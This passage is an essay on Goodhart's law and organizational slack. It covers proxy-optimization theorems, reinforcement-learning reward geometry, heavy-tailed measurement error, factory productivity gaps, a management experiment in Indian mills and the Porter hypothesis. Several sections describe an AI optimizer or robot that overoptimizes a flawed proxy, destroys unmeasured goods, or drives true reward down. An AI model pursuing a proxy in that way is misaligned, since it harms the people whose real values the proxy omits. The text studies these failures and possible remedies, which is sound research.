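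Optimizing one good when there is no slack doesn't always lower true utility. Suppose happiness mattered twice as much as beauty, so that true utility was 2*x* + *y*. A society on the frontier with 1 unit of happiness and 4.17 of beauty has no slack, but completely optimizing happiness would raise its utility from 6.17 to 8.50. Like John Wentworth's perfectionist nail factory, it started with too little of the measured good. Optimization can also lower utility when there is plenty of slack. In the workshop, where true utility is products times upkeep, an owner who starts with 10 of each and 80 idle hours has enormous slack, yet ends with 100 products, no upkeep and a utility of zero. Slack can make up for the loss of an omitted good only if the measured good can substitute for it.

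Neth's other objection is that compactness is too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a floor. If utility can never fall below zero, the set in the condition contains every affordable state, including those with indefinitely low amounts of some good, so it is not compact. Yet one can squeeze *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states, and the optimizer will still end up in the same corner.

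Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility has some omitted good above its minimum. Complete optimization leaves all the omitted goods at their minimum, so it misses the best state. In the happiness example, the best state has about 3.32 of each good and a utility of 6.64, and optimizing the proxy falls short of this by about 2.4. This shortfall, which Neth calls the ideal proxy loss, is also the most utility anyone should give up to find out true utility and maximize it instead.

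*Actual Balance* requires that some omitted good is above its minimum at the start, and that every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the start. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition, since no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25. The start at (2, 2) does not, and the actual proxy loss from there (the utility at the start minus the utility at the end) is −0.25, a small gain.

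Given Theorem 1, Neth's conclusion follows almost immediately from Actual Balance, which is useful as a test for real cases. The test is whether the system would be worse than it is today with as little as possible of the omitted good and as much as possible of everything else. Neth finds it plausible that the world passes, since it is already "somewhat well-rounded". That is easy to accept where the omitted good is essential, as upkeep is in the workshop, but much harder to accept where it is a minor benefit and the system is very wasteful.

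### Proxies that count every good

The theorems cover proxies that leave out some goods. A proxy might instead count every good but weight them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which some such proxies are still catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimization brings human value to its lowest possible level.

How much a wrong weight matters depends on the shape of the frontier. If the optimizer in Neth's example weights beauty three times as heavily as happiness, it ends with 2.32 of happiness and 3.91 of beauty. True utility is then 6.23 instead of 6.64, a modest loss for a large error. The workshop's frontier is a straight line, so even a tiny error can cause a large loss. An optimizer that weights a product at 1.01 and a unit of upkeep at 1 will choose 100 products and no upkeep, because that scores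 101 and an even split scores only 100.5. True utility is products times upkeep, so this choice yields zero, the lowest value on the frontier.

### Giving the optimizer only the slack

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider preventing the harm by requiring the robot to leave every omitted good exactly as it found it. From (3, 3), the robot can then raise happiness to 3.58, for a utility of 6.58, very close to the best possible. From (2, 2), it reaches a utility of 6. The robot can use only the slack, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. But it has to hold steady many goods that nobody has managed to list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard.

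They also consider letting the human change the proxy from time to time. This doesn't help with an arbitrary robot, which might destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a negligible gain in a counted one. The only safe response is to switch it off at once. Changing the proxy does help if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted good only as far as needed to increase a counted one. The human can then make the proxy out of the goods that currently have the highest sensitivity. Each small step moves resources to where they matter more, so true utility rises as long as the human revises the proxy often enough. Combining revisions with the rule about omitted goods, and counting the most and least sensitive goods each time, leads to the best feasible state.

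Neth objects that this requires measuring the sensitivity of every good in every state, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests the more modest approach of optimizing until things start getting worse and then stopping. This requires knowing only whether true utility is going up or down, but even that is hard to tell when effects are delayed or something else is changing at the same time.

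### Optimization inside a polytope

The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not specify the route an optimizer takes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes this route for programs that learn by trial and error. It represents every policy as a point in a flat-faced solid and every reward as a direction. It assumes steepest ascent, in which the optimizer always moves in the feasible direction that increases the proxy fastest. Common training methods should roughly follow this route.

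Training starts in the interior of the solid, where no constraint blocks it, so it moves in a straight line in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises along this line, because each step is also partly a step in the direction of true reward.

Eventually the route hits a face of the solid and can't go straight on, so it turns and follows the face in the direction that still increases the proxy fastest. Moving in this direction may reduce the true reward, even though neither reward function has changed.

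The workshop's triangle shows both possibilities. The proxy points in the direction of products, at 45 degrees to the line perpendicular to the sloping edge. If a unit of upkeep is worth twice as much as a product, true reward points about 63 degrees away from the proxy. True reward starts at 120, with 40 products and 40 units of upkeep. It rises to 140 as production reaches 60, then falls to 100 as the workshop moves along the edge to 100 products. If a product is worth twice as much as a unit of upkeep, the angle is about 27 degrees, and true reward rises from 120 to 160 and then to 200. In general, true reward can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face.

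A solid in many dimensions has many faces, and the route turns each time it reaches a new one. The proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next, so the route turns further away from the proxy's direction. This explains why a fall in true reward becomes more likely as optimization pressure increases.

However, an optimizer can reach a face before it reaches the Pareto frontier. The workshop's sloping edge allows movement in only two directions, but a face of a higher-dimensional solid allows many. The direction that increases the proxy fastest may reduce true reward, while a slightly slower direction along the same face would increase both. The optimizer then reduces true reward while there is still slack, because it follows the fastest direction.

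### How often true reward fell

The same paper reports experiments in small artificial environments. These were square grids with 2 to 14 cells on a side, grids with a cliff that the program could slip off, branching trees, and worlds with up to 512 states and random transitions between them. In each environment, the researchers drew two rewards at random and treated one as the true reward. They mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from close copies of the true reward to rewards nearly unrelated to it. They then optimized each proxy under increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

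This gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of them, true reward ended below a level it had reached under weaker pressure. In further tests, the drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and smaller when the program gave less weight to the future. The number of states made no significant difference.

The 19.3% can't serve as an estimate for real systems. It depends on the environments and rewards the researchers chose, and a random blend of two rewards differs a lot from a manager's tally that leaves out upkeep. Every run also started from a policy that picks actions at random, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The experiments did not test organizations that have already made their obvious improvements, which start much closer to the boundary.

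The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the true reward is known to lie within some angle θ of the proxy. If the route turns far enough from the proxy, some reward within that angle will be more than 90 degrees from the direction of travel, so continuing would lower it. This happens once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its gain in the proxy's own direction, and training stops there. In the workshop, the slide along the edge is 45 degrees from the proxy. An owner who knows the true reward is within 30 degrees of the proxy can therefore continue to 100 products, while one who knows only that it is within 60 degrees should stop at the edge.

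Early stopping prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. In the random worlds the mean loss was about 10% and the median was close to zero, while in the cliff worlds the mean and median were both above 40%. These losses arise because the rule ends training as soon as any reward within angle θ of the proxy would fall, even though most of those rewards would keep rising. The rule also needs a correct value for θ. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is larger than θ, the drop can be as large as with no stopping rule.

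### Failures without any conflict over resources

A proxy can also fail when the goods do not compete. For example, a fund might receive many applications whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. It scores 99% of them exactly, but a clerical error adds 10 points to the other 1%, regardless of quality. The fund then supports the applications with the highest scores.

| Share supported | Average quality |
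|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.50 |

As the fund becomes more selective, the quality of the applications it supports rises at first, then falls, until it supports only applications that scored highly by mistake. The fund didn't have to give up quality, because plenty of excellent applications have correct scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a general version of this. They treat the measure as the goal plus an error, usually independent of the goal, and ask what happens to the goal as one selects ever higher values of the measure. The answer depends on how common very large errors are. If both the goal and the error follow normal distributions, the average goal keeps rising, although its correlation with the measure slowly fades among the top scores. Suppose instead that the goal is limited to a range, as quality is here, while the error follows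 a power law, so that very large errors are rare but not negligible. The average goal then rises, falls, and ends up where it would have been without any selection. An extreme score in this case is nearly always the result of an extreme error, which carries no information about the goal. (The slips in the example are all the same size, so a fund that supported fewer than 1% would do better again. A power law always has larger errors further out.)

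They also derive a rough limit on how selective one should be. If measure and goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, choosing less than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is much less strict if very large values of the goal are common. When they are more common than very large errors, the measure remains an excellent guide no matter how selective one is.

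In these examples, selection at worst achieves nothing as long as the errors are independent of the goal. When the two are linked, selection can make the goal worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have a heavier tail where the goal is worse, and selecting on the measure then drives the average goal down without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two further cases without independence. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal still grows without limit, so the link does little harm. In the other case, large errors tend to occur where the goal is small, and the average goal falls towards zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what one would expect from independent errors. These are constructed examples, and neither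 paper measures how common such links are in practice.

A single error in an agent's values can be enough to make optimization harmful. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. It values the four possible settings as humans do, except for one that causes a collision, which humans value at 0 and the agent at 1. If the agent chooses among the settings at random, the average human value is 0.5. They model optimization pressure by multiplying the probability of each setting by *e*<sup>*kg*</sup>, where *g* is the agent's value for the setting and *k* is the pressure, and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. At *k* = 10 the average human value is about 0.26, and at *k* = 50 it is below 0.01. They prove that whenever humans consider no state perfect, an error about one state is enough to allow a catastrophic proxy, however many states there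 are. The proof shows that such an error is possible but doesn't establish how likely training is to produce it.

Failures like these need a different remedy from those caused by a shortage of resources. The fund could score each application three times independently and use the middle score, which would remove nearly all the slips. Using the average would not, because one large error can distort it. In Neth's example, happiness is already measured exactly and beauty declines only because its resources go to happiness, so better measurement would not help.

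## Factories: unequal productivity and the gains from better management

### How far apart factories are

Factories in the same industry differ widely in how much they produce from their inputs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024), working with the Census Bureau, publishes measures of this spread for 86 American manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. Its statisticians divide each plant's revenue, adjusted for price changes, by its inputs, then take the logarithm and subtract the industry average. The interquartile range is the difference between the values for the plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles. Because these values are logarithms, the exponential of the range is the ratio of the two plants' productivity.

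In 2021 the range for output per hour averaged 0.954, so in the average industry the plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour as the one at the 25th. Some of that gap comes from equipment, because a plant with more machines per worker produces more per hour even if it is run no better. Total factor productivity (TFP) allows for this by counting all inputs together. Its range was 0.532, a ratio of about 1.7.

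| Ratio of the 75th to the 25th percentile, average industry | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, all plants counting equally | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Output per hour, plants weighted by hours worked | 2.13 | 2.55 |
| TFP, all plants counting equally | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| TFP, plants weighted by inputs | 1.58 | 1.63 |

The gaps are nearly as wide in the weighted rows, where large plants have more influence, so small workshops can't be the whole explanation. All four gaps grew over 34 years in which weak plants could have copied strong ones or gone out of business. If the plant at the 25th percentile could match the one at the 75th, it would make 70% more from the same inputs, so its technical efficiency relative to that plant is about 0.59.

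A wide gap can also open because the frontier has moved. The TFP ratio in beverages reached 3.3 in 2000 and was 1.8 in 2021, while among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers it was 1.3 in 2021. Over the whole period, TFP grew by 23% in beverages but by less than 2% in vehicle bodies and trailers. Perhaps some beverage plants adopted new methods long before others did, though two industries are too few to establish a pattern.

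The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity in the Retail Trade Sector*, released on 30 September 2025, extends the series to shops. It measures real sales per hour of work in 27 retail industries at five-year intervals from 1987 to 2017. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025), the working paper behind the data, finds that the gap between the bottom and the middle of the distribution grew when shops are weighted equally. When they are weighted by employment, the middle of the distribution starts out narrower and narrows further. This is consistent with business shifting towards chains whose branches have similar productivity. However, sales per hour are a poor guide to slack, because a shop can raise them by staffing fewer tills and letting customers queue.

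### Errors, prices and products

The main objection to treating these gaps as slack is that many of them may not exist. The economists Bils, Klenow and Ruane, and separately Rotemberg and White, have raised this objection about measured differences between plants. Even among equally well-run plants, revenue divided by recorded inputs can vary because of recording errors or differences in price or product.

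Recording errors widen the measured spread, as the weather did among the 100 identical farms. Suppose that errors and true productivity are independent and normally distributed in logarithms, and that errors make up a share *q* of the measured variance. The true interquartile range is then the measured one times √(1 − *q*). If errors made up half the variance in American TFP, the range would fall from 0.532 to 0.376 and the ratio from 1.70 to 1.46. If they made up three quarters, the ratio would still be 1.30, and the gap would become negligible only if errors made up nearly all the variance.

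Price differences between plants can bias the figures in either direction, because the adjustment for price changes removes only industry-wide inflation. A bakery with no competitor nearby can charge more for the same loaf, so it will look more productive than it is. An efficient bakery that undercuts its rivals will look less productive than it is because it earns less per loaf.

The beverage category includes products as different as ice, bottled water, beer and spirits. Productivity is easier to compare among plants that make a uniform product. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2010) cites studies of American plants that make cement, block ice, white-pan bread and oak flooring. Even there, productivity at the 90th percentile was about twice that at the 10th.

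If log productivity is normally distributed, the average industry's TFP range in 2021 implies a ratio of about 2.7 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On a logarithmic scale, the cement plants' ratio of 2 is roughly two thirds as wide as that, and nearly four fifths as wide as the spread implied by the 1987 range. So most of the spread appears to remain when the product is uniform, though this comparison doesn't remove errors in the cement plants' records.

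### X-inefficiency and Stigler's reply

Even a real gap in output may not be waste. The economist Harvey Leibenstein opened this dispute in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966). He argued that economists had concentrated on allocative efficiency, which concerns whether an economy makes the right amount of each good, although the evidence suggested that the losses from getting those amounts wrong were trivial.

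*What is X efficiency?* (2016) uses simple arithmetic to show why unnecessary costs can waste more than monopoly pricing does. If a monopoly raises its price by 10% and customers buy 10% less, the loss to society is the area of a triangle, half the price rise times the fall in sales, or 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the industry's sales. But if the same firm lets its costs run 10% higher than necessary, the whole 10% is lost, about twenty times as much.

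Leibenstein called this second kind of loss X-inefficiency. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a later note on his article, he put it at up to 30 times the allocative loss. He said it arises because employment contracts can't specify everything a worker does, workers choose how much effort to make, and firms do not always maximize profit. According to Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, Leibenstein thought that X-inefficiency was pervasive and that firms were unlikely to use resources efficiently without strong competition.

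Two Ford plants with identical designs are a common example of unequal productivity. The New Zealand Initiative's *'X' is for x-efficiency* cites an economics dictionary's account of a 1981 study, in which the German plant made 50% more cars than the British one with 22% less labour. That is about 1.9 times as many cars per unit of labour.

George Stigler of the University of Chicago replied in 1976 that this apparent waste is another kind of output, such as leisure. The British car workers may have worked at an easier pace, like workshop staff who rest during their "lost" hours. The Ford comparison can't show whether they did, because it records cars and labour but not how hard anyone worked.

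According to the abstract of *X-Inefficiency Xists* (Leibenstein, 1978), Stigler also held that X-efficiency is an illusion and really a matter of ignorance. On this view, a firm that has never heard of a better method may be doing the best it can with what it knows, since finding out costs money. Leisure and ignorance together can explain away almost any shortfall, so Stigler's reply is hard to refute but explains rather little.

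Neither side relied much on data. Perelman called Leibenstein's evidence "spotty". In a letter to the journal, the economist Roger Frantz objected to that description but agreed with Perelman that Stigler had offered no evidence against X-inefficiency. The leisure explanation can still be tested. If owners put up with waste because they get something they value in return, they should not want to keep an improvement that takes it away, let alone extend it to their other factories.

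### An experiment in Indian weaving mills

A team from Stanford, Berkeley and the World Bank, led by the economist Nicholas Bloom, tested this by improving the management of some factories and not others. According to their 2010 draft, they began with 1,081 textile firms around Mumbai and kept the 66 that had 100 to 1,000 employees and wove cotton in two nearby towns. The consulting company Accenture telephoned all 66 and offered free advice, which Stanford and the World Bank paid for. Of these, 34 were interested, and 17 accepted the condition that senior managers give the consultants one day a week.

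The 17 volunteers did not differ significantly from the other firms in assets or management quality. They scored 2.60 on a 1-to-5 scale of management practices, compared with an average of 3.33 for American manufacturers. But owners who cared most about their leisure had good reason to refuse the condition, so the experiment may be weak evidence about them.

These businesses were substantial, averaging about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action. The factory floors were often dirty, and many yarn stores had no system for finding anything. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so frequent that 19% of the workforce was needed to check and mend cloth.

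The researchers randomly assigned 11 firms to the full treatment and used the other six for comparison. In the first month, consultants spent about 15 days at each plant in both groups. They assessed each plant's management, set up records of output, quality, stock and energy use, and recommended changes. For the next four months they worked only with the treated plants, for about 15 days a month, to carry out the recommendations. After that, both groups received light advice in return for continuing to supply data.

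The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices, all standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Workers began to record each defect by type, and managers reviewed the records daily. The plants also maintained their machines more regularly, kept the floor tidy, and began to base pay partly on performance. Few of these changes required new equipment.

In the published version of the paper (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues report that productivity rose by 17% in the first year. IPA reports that output rose by 9.4% and quality defects fell by roughly half. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a record of such trials, reports that defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. Profits rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant per year, and within three years the treated firms had opened more new plants than the comparison firms.

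These estimates are not precise. The 2010 draft put the productivity gain at about 15% and the profit at $500,000, while Bloom and colleagues put the productivity gain at 11% in a 2011 working paper. Seventeen firms are a small sample, and the size of the effect depends on the method of analysis. Productivity rose in all three versions. The objection about mismeasurement is also much weaker here, because random assignment makes errors and price differences equally likely in both groups. If anything, the comparison understates the total effect of consulting, since the other six firms also received a month of diagnosis.

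These mills produced more cloth with fewer faults, although a mill might expect faster production to cause more. They also held less stock, so they had been well inside the frontier for all three goods. They raised output partly by doing more routine maintenance, because their looms then stood idle less. In the workshop, each hour of upkeep meant an hour less production, but the mills had been doing too little upkeep even to maximize output.

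On a logarithmic scale, a 17% gain equals about 30% of the gap in TFP between the 25th and 75th percentiles of American plants. The mills began far behind American factories, so there is no reason to think that less productive American plants would gain as much from the same advice. Still, a few months of work on basic routines produced a gain that is large compared with the ordinary differences between plants.

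### Why the owners had not acted

Bloom and his co-authors found that ignorance was the most important reason factories hadn't adopted better management practices. Owners who didn't measure defects or machine downtime usually knew that others did, but doubted it would raise their own profits. Many had never heard of less common practices, such as daily factory meetings.

Some firms knew about a practice but did not adopt it. In several, directors kept saying they intended to make changes but never found the time. In others, directors disagreed about whether the changes would be profitable, or a family quarrel stopped decisions altogether.

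Competition did little to remove badly run firms. Owners gave senior positions only to family members because they feared that outsiders would steal from them, for example by buying yarn from friends at inflated prices. A firm therefore needed another trusted relative for each new factory, and the number of male relatives predicted its size better than anything else. The best-managed firm in the study had only one plant because its founder had no brothers or sons. New competitors were also rare because starting a firm was expensive. The existing firms had an average of $13 million in assets.

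Stigler's leisure explanation fits these owners badly. They extended the new practices to plants that had not received the consulting, which is hard to explain if the old disorder gave them something they valued more than profit. According to a reader's comment on Blattman's blog post about the study, *Evidence of $100 bills lying on (Indian) sidewalks*, male members of the owning families worked an average of 68 hours a week. That figure is second-hand, but it doesn't suggest that the owners were giving up profit for leisure.

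The ignorance explanation fits much better, but it still supports most of the case for slack, because the mills could have had more cloth, better quality and less stock at the same time and lacked only the knowledge. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the consulting cost $75,000 per treated plant at a reduced research rate, and a firm paying full price would have spent around $250,000. An extra $325,000 a year in profit would cover even the full price in about nine months. But an owner who doubted that consultants could help had no way of knowing this beforehand.

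Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the mills nine years after the experiment. *Do Management Interventions Last?* found that the original treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. The firms most often blamed directors' lack of time and the loss of managers. So part of the gain required continuing attention from a few people whom the family trusted, and directors can be short of time even when the factory floor has plenty of slack.

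After nine years, many practices had spread between plants of the same firm, but few had spread to competing firms. John Wentworth's argument that factories have no slack assumes that people quickly make improvements that make nothing else worse. These practices were profitable and fairly simple, so their limited spread in this small group of firms suggests that such improvements can go unmade for a long time.

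### What happened to the workers

The gains were all in things the owners wanted, and there is little evidence on whether they came at the weavers' expense. IPA mentions that a tidy floor reduces accidents, so better order could plausibly help workers as well as owners. But the results it reports cover quality, inventory and output, not injuries, hours or job satisfaction.

The pay schemes are less clearly good for everyone. IPA credits them with greater efficiency and better attendance. If workers came in more often because the bonus was worth more to them than a day at home, they gained too. If the scheme punished absences they needed for illness or family, they gave up that time to produce some of the extra cloth. Output figures look the same in both cases. Stigler's point about leisure still applies here, because the people who lose leisure may not be the ones who chose the new system.

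According to the 2010 draft, the firms did not change the number of production workers during the experiment, so immediate layoffs in production cannot explain the productivity gain. But a mill with half as many defects will eventually need fewer people to check and mend cloth, and the effect on those workers depends on whether the firm dismisses them or expands.

### Energy use in British factories

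A factory pays for its energy but not for the carbon dioxide it emits, unless a tax or permit scheme charges for it, so its managers count only part of the benefit of saving energy. *Modern Management* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2010) matched a telephone survey of management in British firms with official records for 272 establishments. It measured energy intensity as spending on energy divided by the value of output.

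The survey scored 18 practices from 1 to 5. Interviewers asked open questions about what happened in the factory and didn't tell managers they were scoring the answers, to keep them from flattering themselves. The interviewers also knew nothing about the firm's finances. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management score was associated with 17.4% lower energy intensity and 3.7% higher total factor productivity. The energy estimate is quite uncertain, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 33%.

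Good management could have raised energy use instead, for example by running machines more intensively. The study suggests two reasons why it didn't. Lean manufacturing, which Toyota developed, deliberately cuts wasted materials and energy. Well-run firms may also be better at acting on ideas that involve more than one department. A project to save energy often takes money from the maintenance budget but saves money for operations, so the head of maintenance has little reason to propose it. A department can therefore block a change that would help the whole business because its own accounts would look worse, whereas Wentworth expects departments to argue only over changes that harm something the business values.

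The researchers checked whether prices could explain the result, since a well-managed firm may charge more for its products, which would lower energy spending as a share of revenue without saving any energy. They repeated the analysis with variable costs in place of revenue, and the result did not fundamentally change.

Cause is harder to establish. New owners with money to spend, for example, might hire consultants who improve a firm's management scores and separately replace its boilers. The energy records run from 1999 to 2004 and the management survey took place in 2006, so a firm that prospered in the earlier years, perhaps thanks to low energy costs, could also have spent some of its profits on better management later. The researchers controlled for industry, region, size and workforce skills, which removes some of these possibilities, but they could control only for what they could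 measure. Bloom and colleagues describe their finding as a correlation, and they planned to use the Indian experiment to test for an effect. The consultants recorded energy use in the mills, but IPA's summary includes no result for it.

Better-managed firms used less energy and fewer materials for their output, but more capital and more labour (measured by the total wage bill). Some of the 17.4% reduction in energy intensity may therefore come from newer machines and more skilled people replacing fuel, rather than from eliminating slack. TFP was still higher after counting those extra inputs, which points to some real slack.

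The larger wage bill is also weak evidence that workers are better off. It seems to come from employing more skilled people, not from paying the same people more. The study used average working hours as a control in its productivity analysis but did not test whether they changed with management. Factories also score higher on the survey for setting demanding targets and dismissing people who perform badly, so some workers may well prefer a factory with a lower score.

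The main limit on the climate benefit is that firms save energy only as far as it is profitable. In the British sample, energy averaged about 1.7% of the value of output, so a 17.4% reduction is worth only about 0.3% of output to the owner. Growth can also outweigh the savings. The better-managed British firms spent more on energy in total because they were larger.

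## Environmental regulation: whether it can raise profits

Environmental rules require firms to cut pollution more than they would for their own benefit, so most economists have assumed that the rules lower profits. In 1991 Michael Porter, who later wrote about the productivity frontier, argued that strict rules often make firms more competitive, a claim known as the *Porter hypothesis*.

### The case for profitable regulation

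Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, treat pollution as a form of waste. A factory pays for materials that leave as smoke or sludge, and often pays again to store and dispose of them. Reducing pollution should therefore often reduce costs or improve the product. They call these gains "innovation offsets" and argue that they sometimes exceed the whole cost of complying with a rule.

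Economists usually object that companies would already have taken any such profitable opportunities, just as John Wentworth argues that someone would already have picked up a $100 bill lying in Grand Central Station. Porter and van der Linde reply that companies have limited attention and poor information. One large chemical producer thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. In the Environmental Protection Agency's Green Lights programme, companies volunteered to review their electricity use in return for advice. Nearly 80% of the lighting projects they reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining.

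A rule can draw managers' attention to waste like this and press them to remove it. Porter and van der Linde think strict rules may do this better than lax ones. A firm can meet a lax rule by adding a filter at the end of the pipe, while a strict rule may require it to redesign the whole process. For example, when regulators made Dow Chemical close some wastewater ponds, the company changed how it cleaned hydrochloric gas. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year.

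Porter and van der Linde's broadest evidence comes from INFORM, an environmental research organization that studied 29 American chemical plants. Of 181 activities that reduced waste at its source, only one raised net costs. Of the 38 with payback data, nearly two thirds recovered the investment within six months. However, the plants had chosen these activities. A plant that found a redesign too expensive would probably have installed a filter or paid for disposal instead, and the redesign would not appear in the list. They concede that a list of cases, however long, does not prove that companies can always innovate.

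### Why a constraint can't help a perfect optimizer

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that offsets are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. The theoretical objection starts with *F*, the set of options open to a firm, and *F*′, the smaller set that a new rule permits. Every option in *F*′ is also in *F*, so the highest profit in *F*′ can't exceed the highest profit in *F*. The rule therefore can't raise the profit of a firm that has already found its most profitable option.

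The argument does not apply to a firm that has missed its best option, so the dispute is about slack. But slack alone does not settle the dispute, because finding a better method costs money and may fail. Suppose a dye factory earns a profit of 100 a year and a new rule requires it to halve its pollution. A filter would meet the rule but reduce profit to 95. A redesign would meet the rule and raise profit to 108, but the owner does not know whether a redesign is possible at his plant. Finding out costs 3, and he thinks there is a one in four chance that it is possible.

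Without the rule, the search has an expected gain of 8/4 = 2, so he doesn't search. With the rule, a successful redesign also lets him avoid the filter and is worth 13. The expected gain rises to 3.25, so he searches. He earns 105 if he succeeds and 92 if he fails. The table shows the average profit of many such firms, depending on how often redesigns actually work.

| | Redesign works in 1 of 4 firms | Redesign works in 3 of 4 firms |
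|---|---|---|
| No rule, no search | 100 | 100 |
| Rule that prescribes the filter | 95 | 95 |
| Rule that leaves the method open | 95.25 | 101.75 |

In the first column, the owners are right about the odds. The rule makes them search, and a quarter of them end up richer than before. That would provide plenty of successful firms for case studies, even though owners lose money on average. In the second column, the owners are too pessimistic, and the rule raises average profit by correcting their mistake. Owners who knew the true odds would have searched without any rule and earned an average of 103. In this example, a rule raises average profits only if firms have both missed good options and underestimated the value of looking for them, much as the owners of the Indian weaving mills doubted that better management would pay.

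*Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) separated three claims that people had been making under Porter's name. The *weak* version holds that regulation spurs certain kinds of innovation, which is true in both columns of the example. The *strong* version holds that regulation leads firms to innovations that increase their profits, which is true on average only in the second column. The *narrow* version holds that regulation spurs innovation only when it sets a goal and leaves the method to the firm. The open rule does better than the prescribed filter in both columns, though only slightly in the first.

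### Why firms might miss profitable changes

*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reviews theories of why an environmental rule might raise profits, including two that describe slack inside the firm. In the first, managers put off investments that cost money now and pay later, and a legal deadline makes them invest. In the second, managers know more than the head of the firm about the cost of new technology, and they exaggerate it to keep some of the money for themselves. A rule can reduce what they gain by exaggerating.

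Slack can also exist between firms, even when each firm makes the best choice for itself. If competitors can copy part of what a firm learns from research, each firm does too little research. A rule that requires all of them to adopt cleaner technology may then leave the whole industry better off.

Other theories explain higher profits without any slack. If a rule limits production or keeps out new competitors, prices rise and existing firms earn more at their customers' expense. Shaw and Stroup, in *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency?*, give the example of logging restrictions that protected the northern spotted owl. The restrictions sharply reduced logging in public forests and raised timber prices, which helped companies such as Weyerhaeuser that logged mainly on their own land. Rising profits after a new rule therefore don't by themselves show that the rule removed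 waste.

Shaw and Stroup also reject the idea that many firms need a shock to become efficient, arguing that global competition leaves only lean and innovative ones. The wide productivity gaps between American plants and the long survival of badly run Indian mills are both evidence against this. Their stronger point is that the profit motive already reduces some waste. Cutting the aluminium in each drinks can by 1% saves manufacturers $20 million a year, so they have good reason to do it without a rule.

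### Savings compared with what?

Some of the savings in Porter and van der Linde's cases exist only because of regulation. At one 3M plant, switching from solvents to water for coating tablets cost $60,000 and saved $180,000 in pollution-control equipment and $15,000 a year in solvents. This is an excellent investment for a firm that has to comply anyway. Without the rule, 3M would not have needed the equipment, and the savings on solvents would have taken four years to cover the $60,000.

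The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts, faced closure for violating its discharge permits. It spent $220,000 on a system that cleaned and reused its plating water, when an ordinary treatment plant would have cost about $500,000. The system also saved over $115,000 a year, enough to pay for itself in less than two years, and improved the quality of the plating. Robbins therefore probably had some slack. But the annual savings include savings on disposal costs and laboratory fees, some of which may result from environmental rules.

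A successful project can also hide a larger loss elsewhere in the same company. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, Palmer and her co-authors contacted Dow and three other firms from the list of successes, and an official at each said that environmental protection was a significant net cost to the company. The critics also cited Commerce Department figures showing that American spending on pollution control in 1992 was $102 billion and the offsets were less than $2 billion.

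That comparison would settle the matter if firms could measure offsets reliably, but many probably can't. In the official survey of pollution spending, managers report what they would not have spent without regulation. If a factory replaces an old boiler with one that burns less fuel and emits less, it is hard to tell how much of the price was due to regulation. A study of productivity avoids this problem because any savings should appear in the plant's total inputs and output, however the manager classifies them.

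### Research rises, but patents don't

Jaffe and Palmer tested whether regulation is associated with more innovation, using data on American manufacturing industries from the 1970s to about 1990. They compared each industry's research spending with its spending on pollution control in the previous year. They controlled for the industry's size, government research, lasting differences between industries, and changes that affected all industries in the same year.

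When an industry's compliance costs rose, its research spending rose soon afterwards, as the weak version predicts, but there was little sign that its successful patent applications also rose. Perhaps the extra research went into adapting known equipment, which produces few patents. The patent counts are also imprecise, because the patent office classifies inventions by technology and not by the industry that made them. A fuel-injection controller from General Motors, for example, would probably count as electronics. An earlier study by Lanjouw and Mody looked only at environmental patents and found that they increased one to two years after compliance costs rose.

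These results fit both columns of the dye-works table. Firms do more research when a rule gives them a reason to, but neither study shows whether the research was worth its cost.

### Oil refineries in Los Angeles

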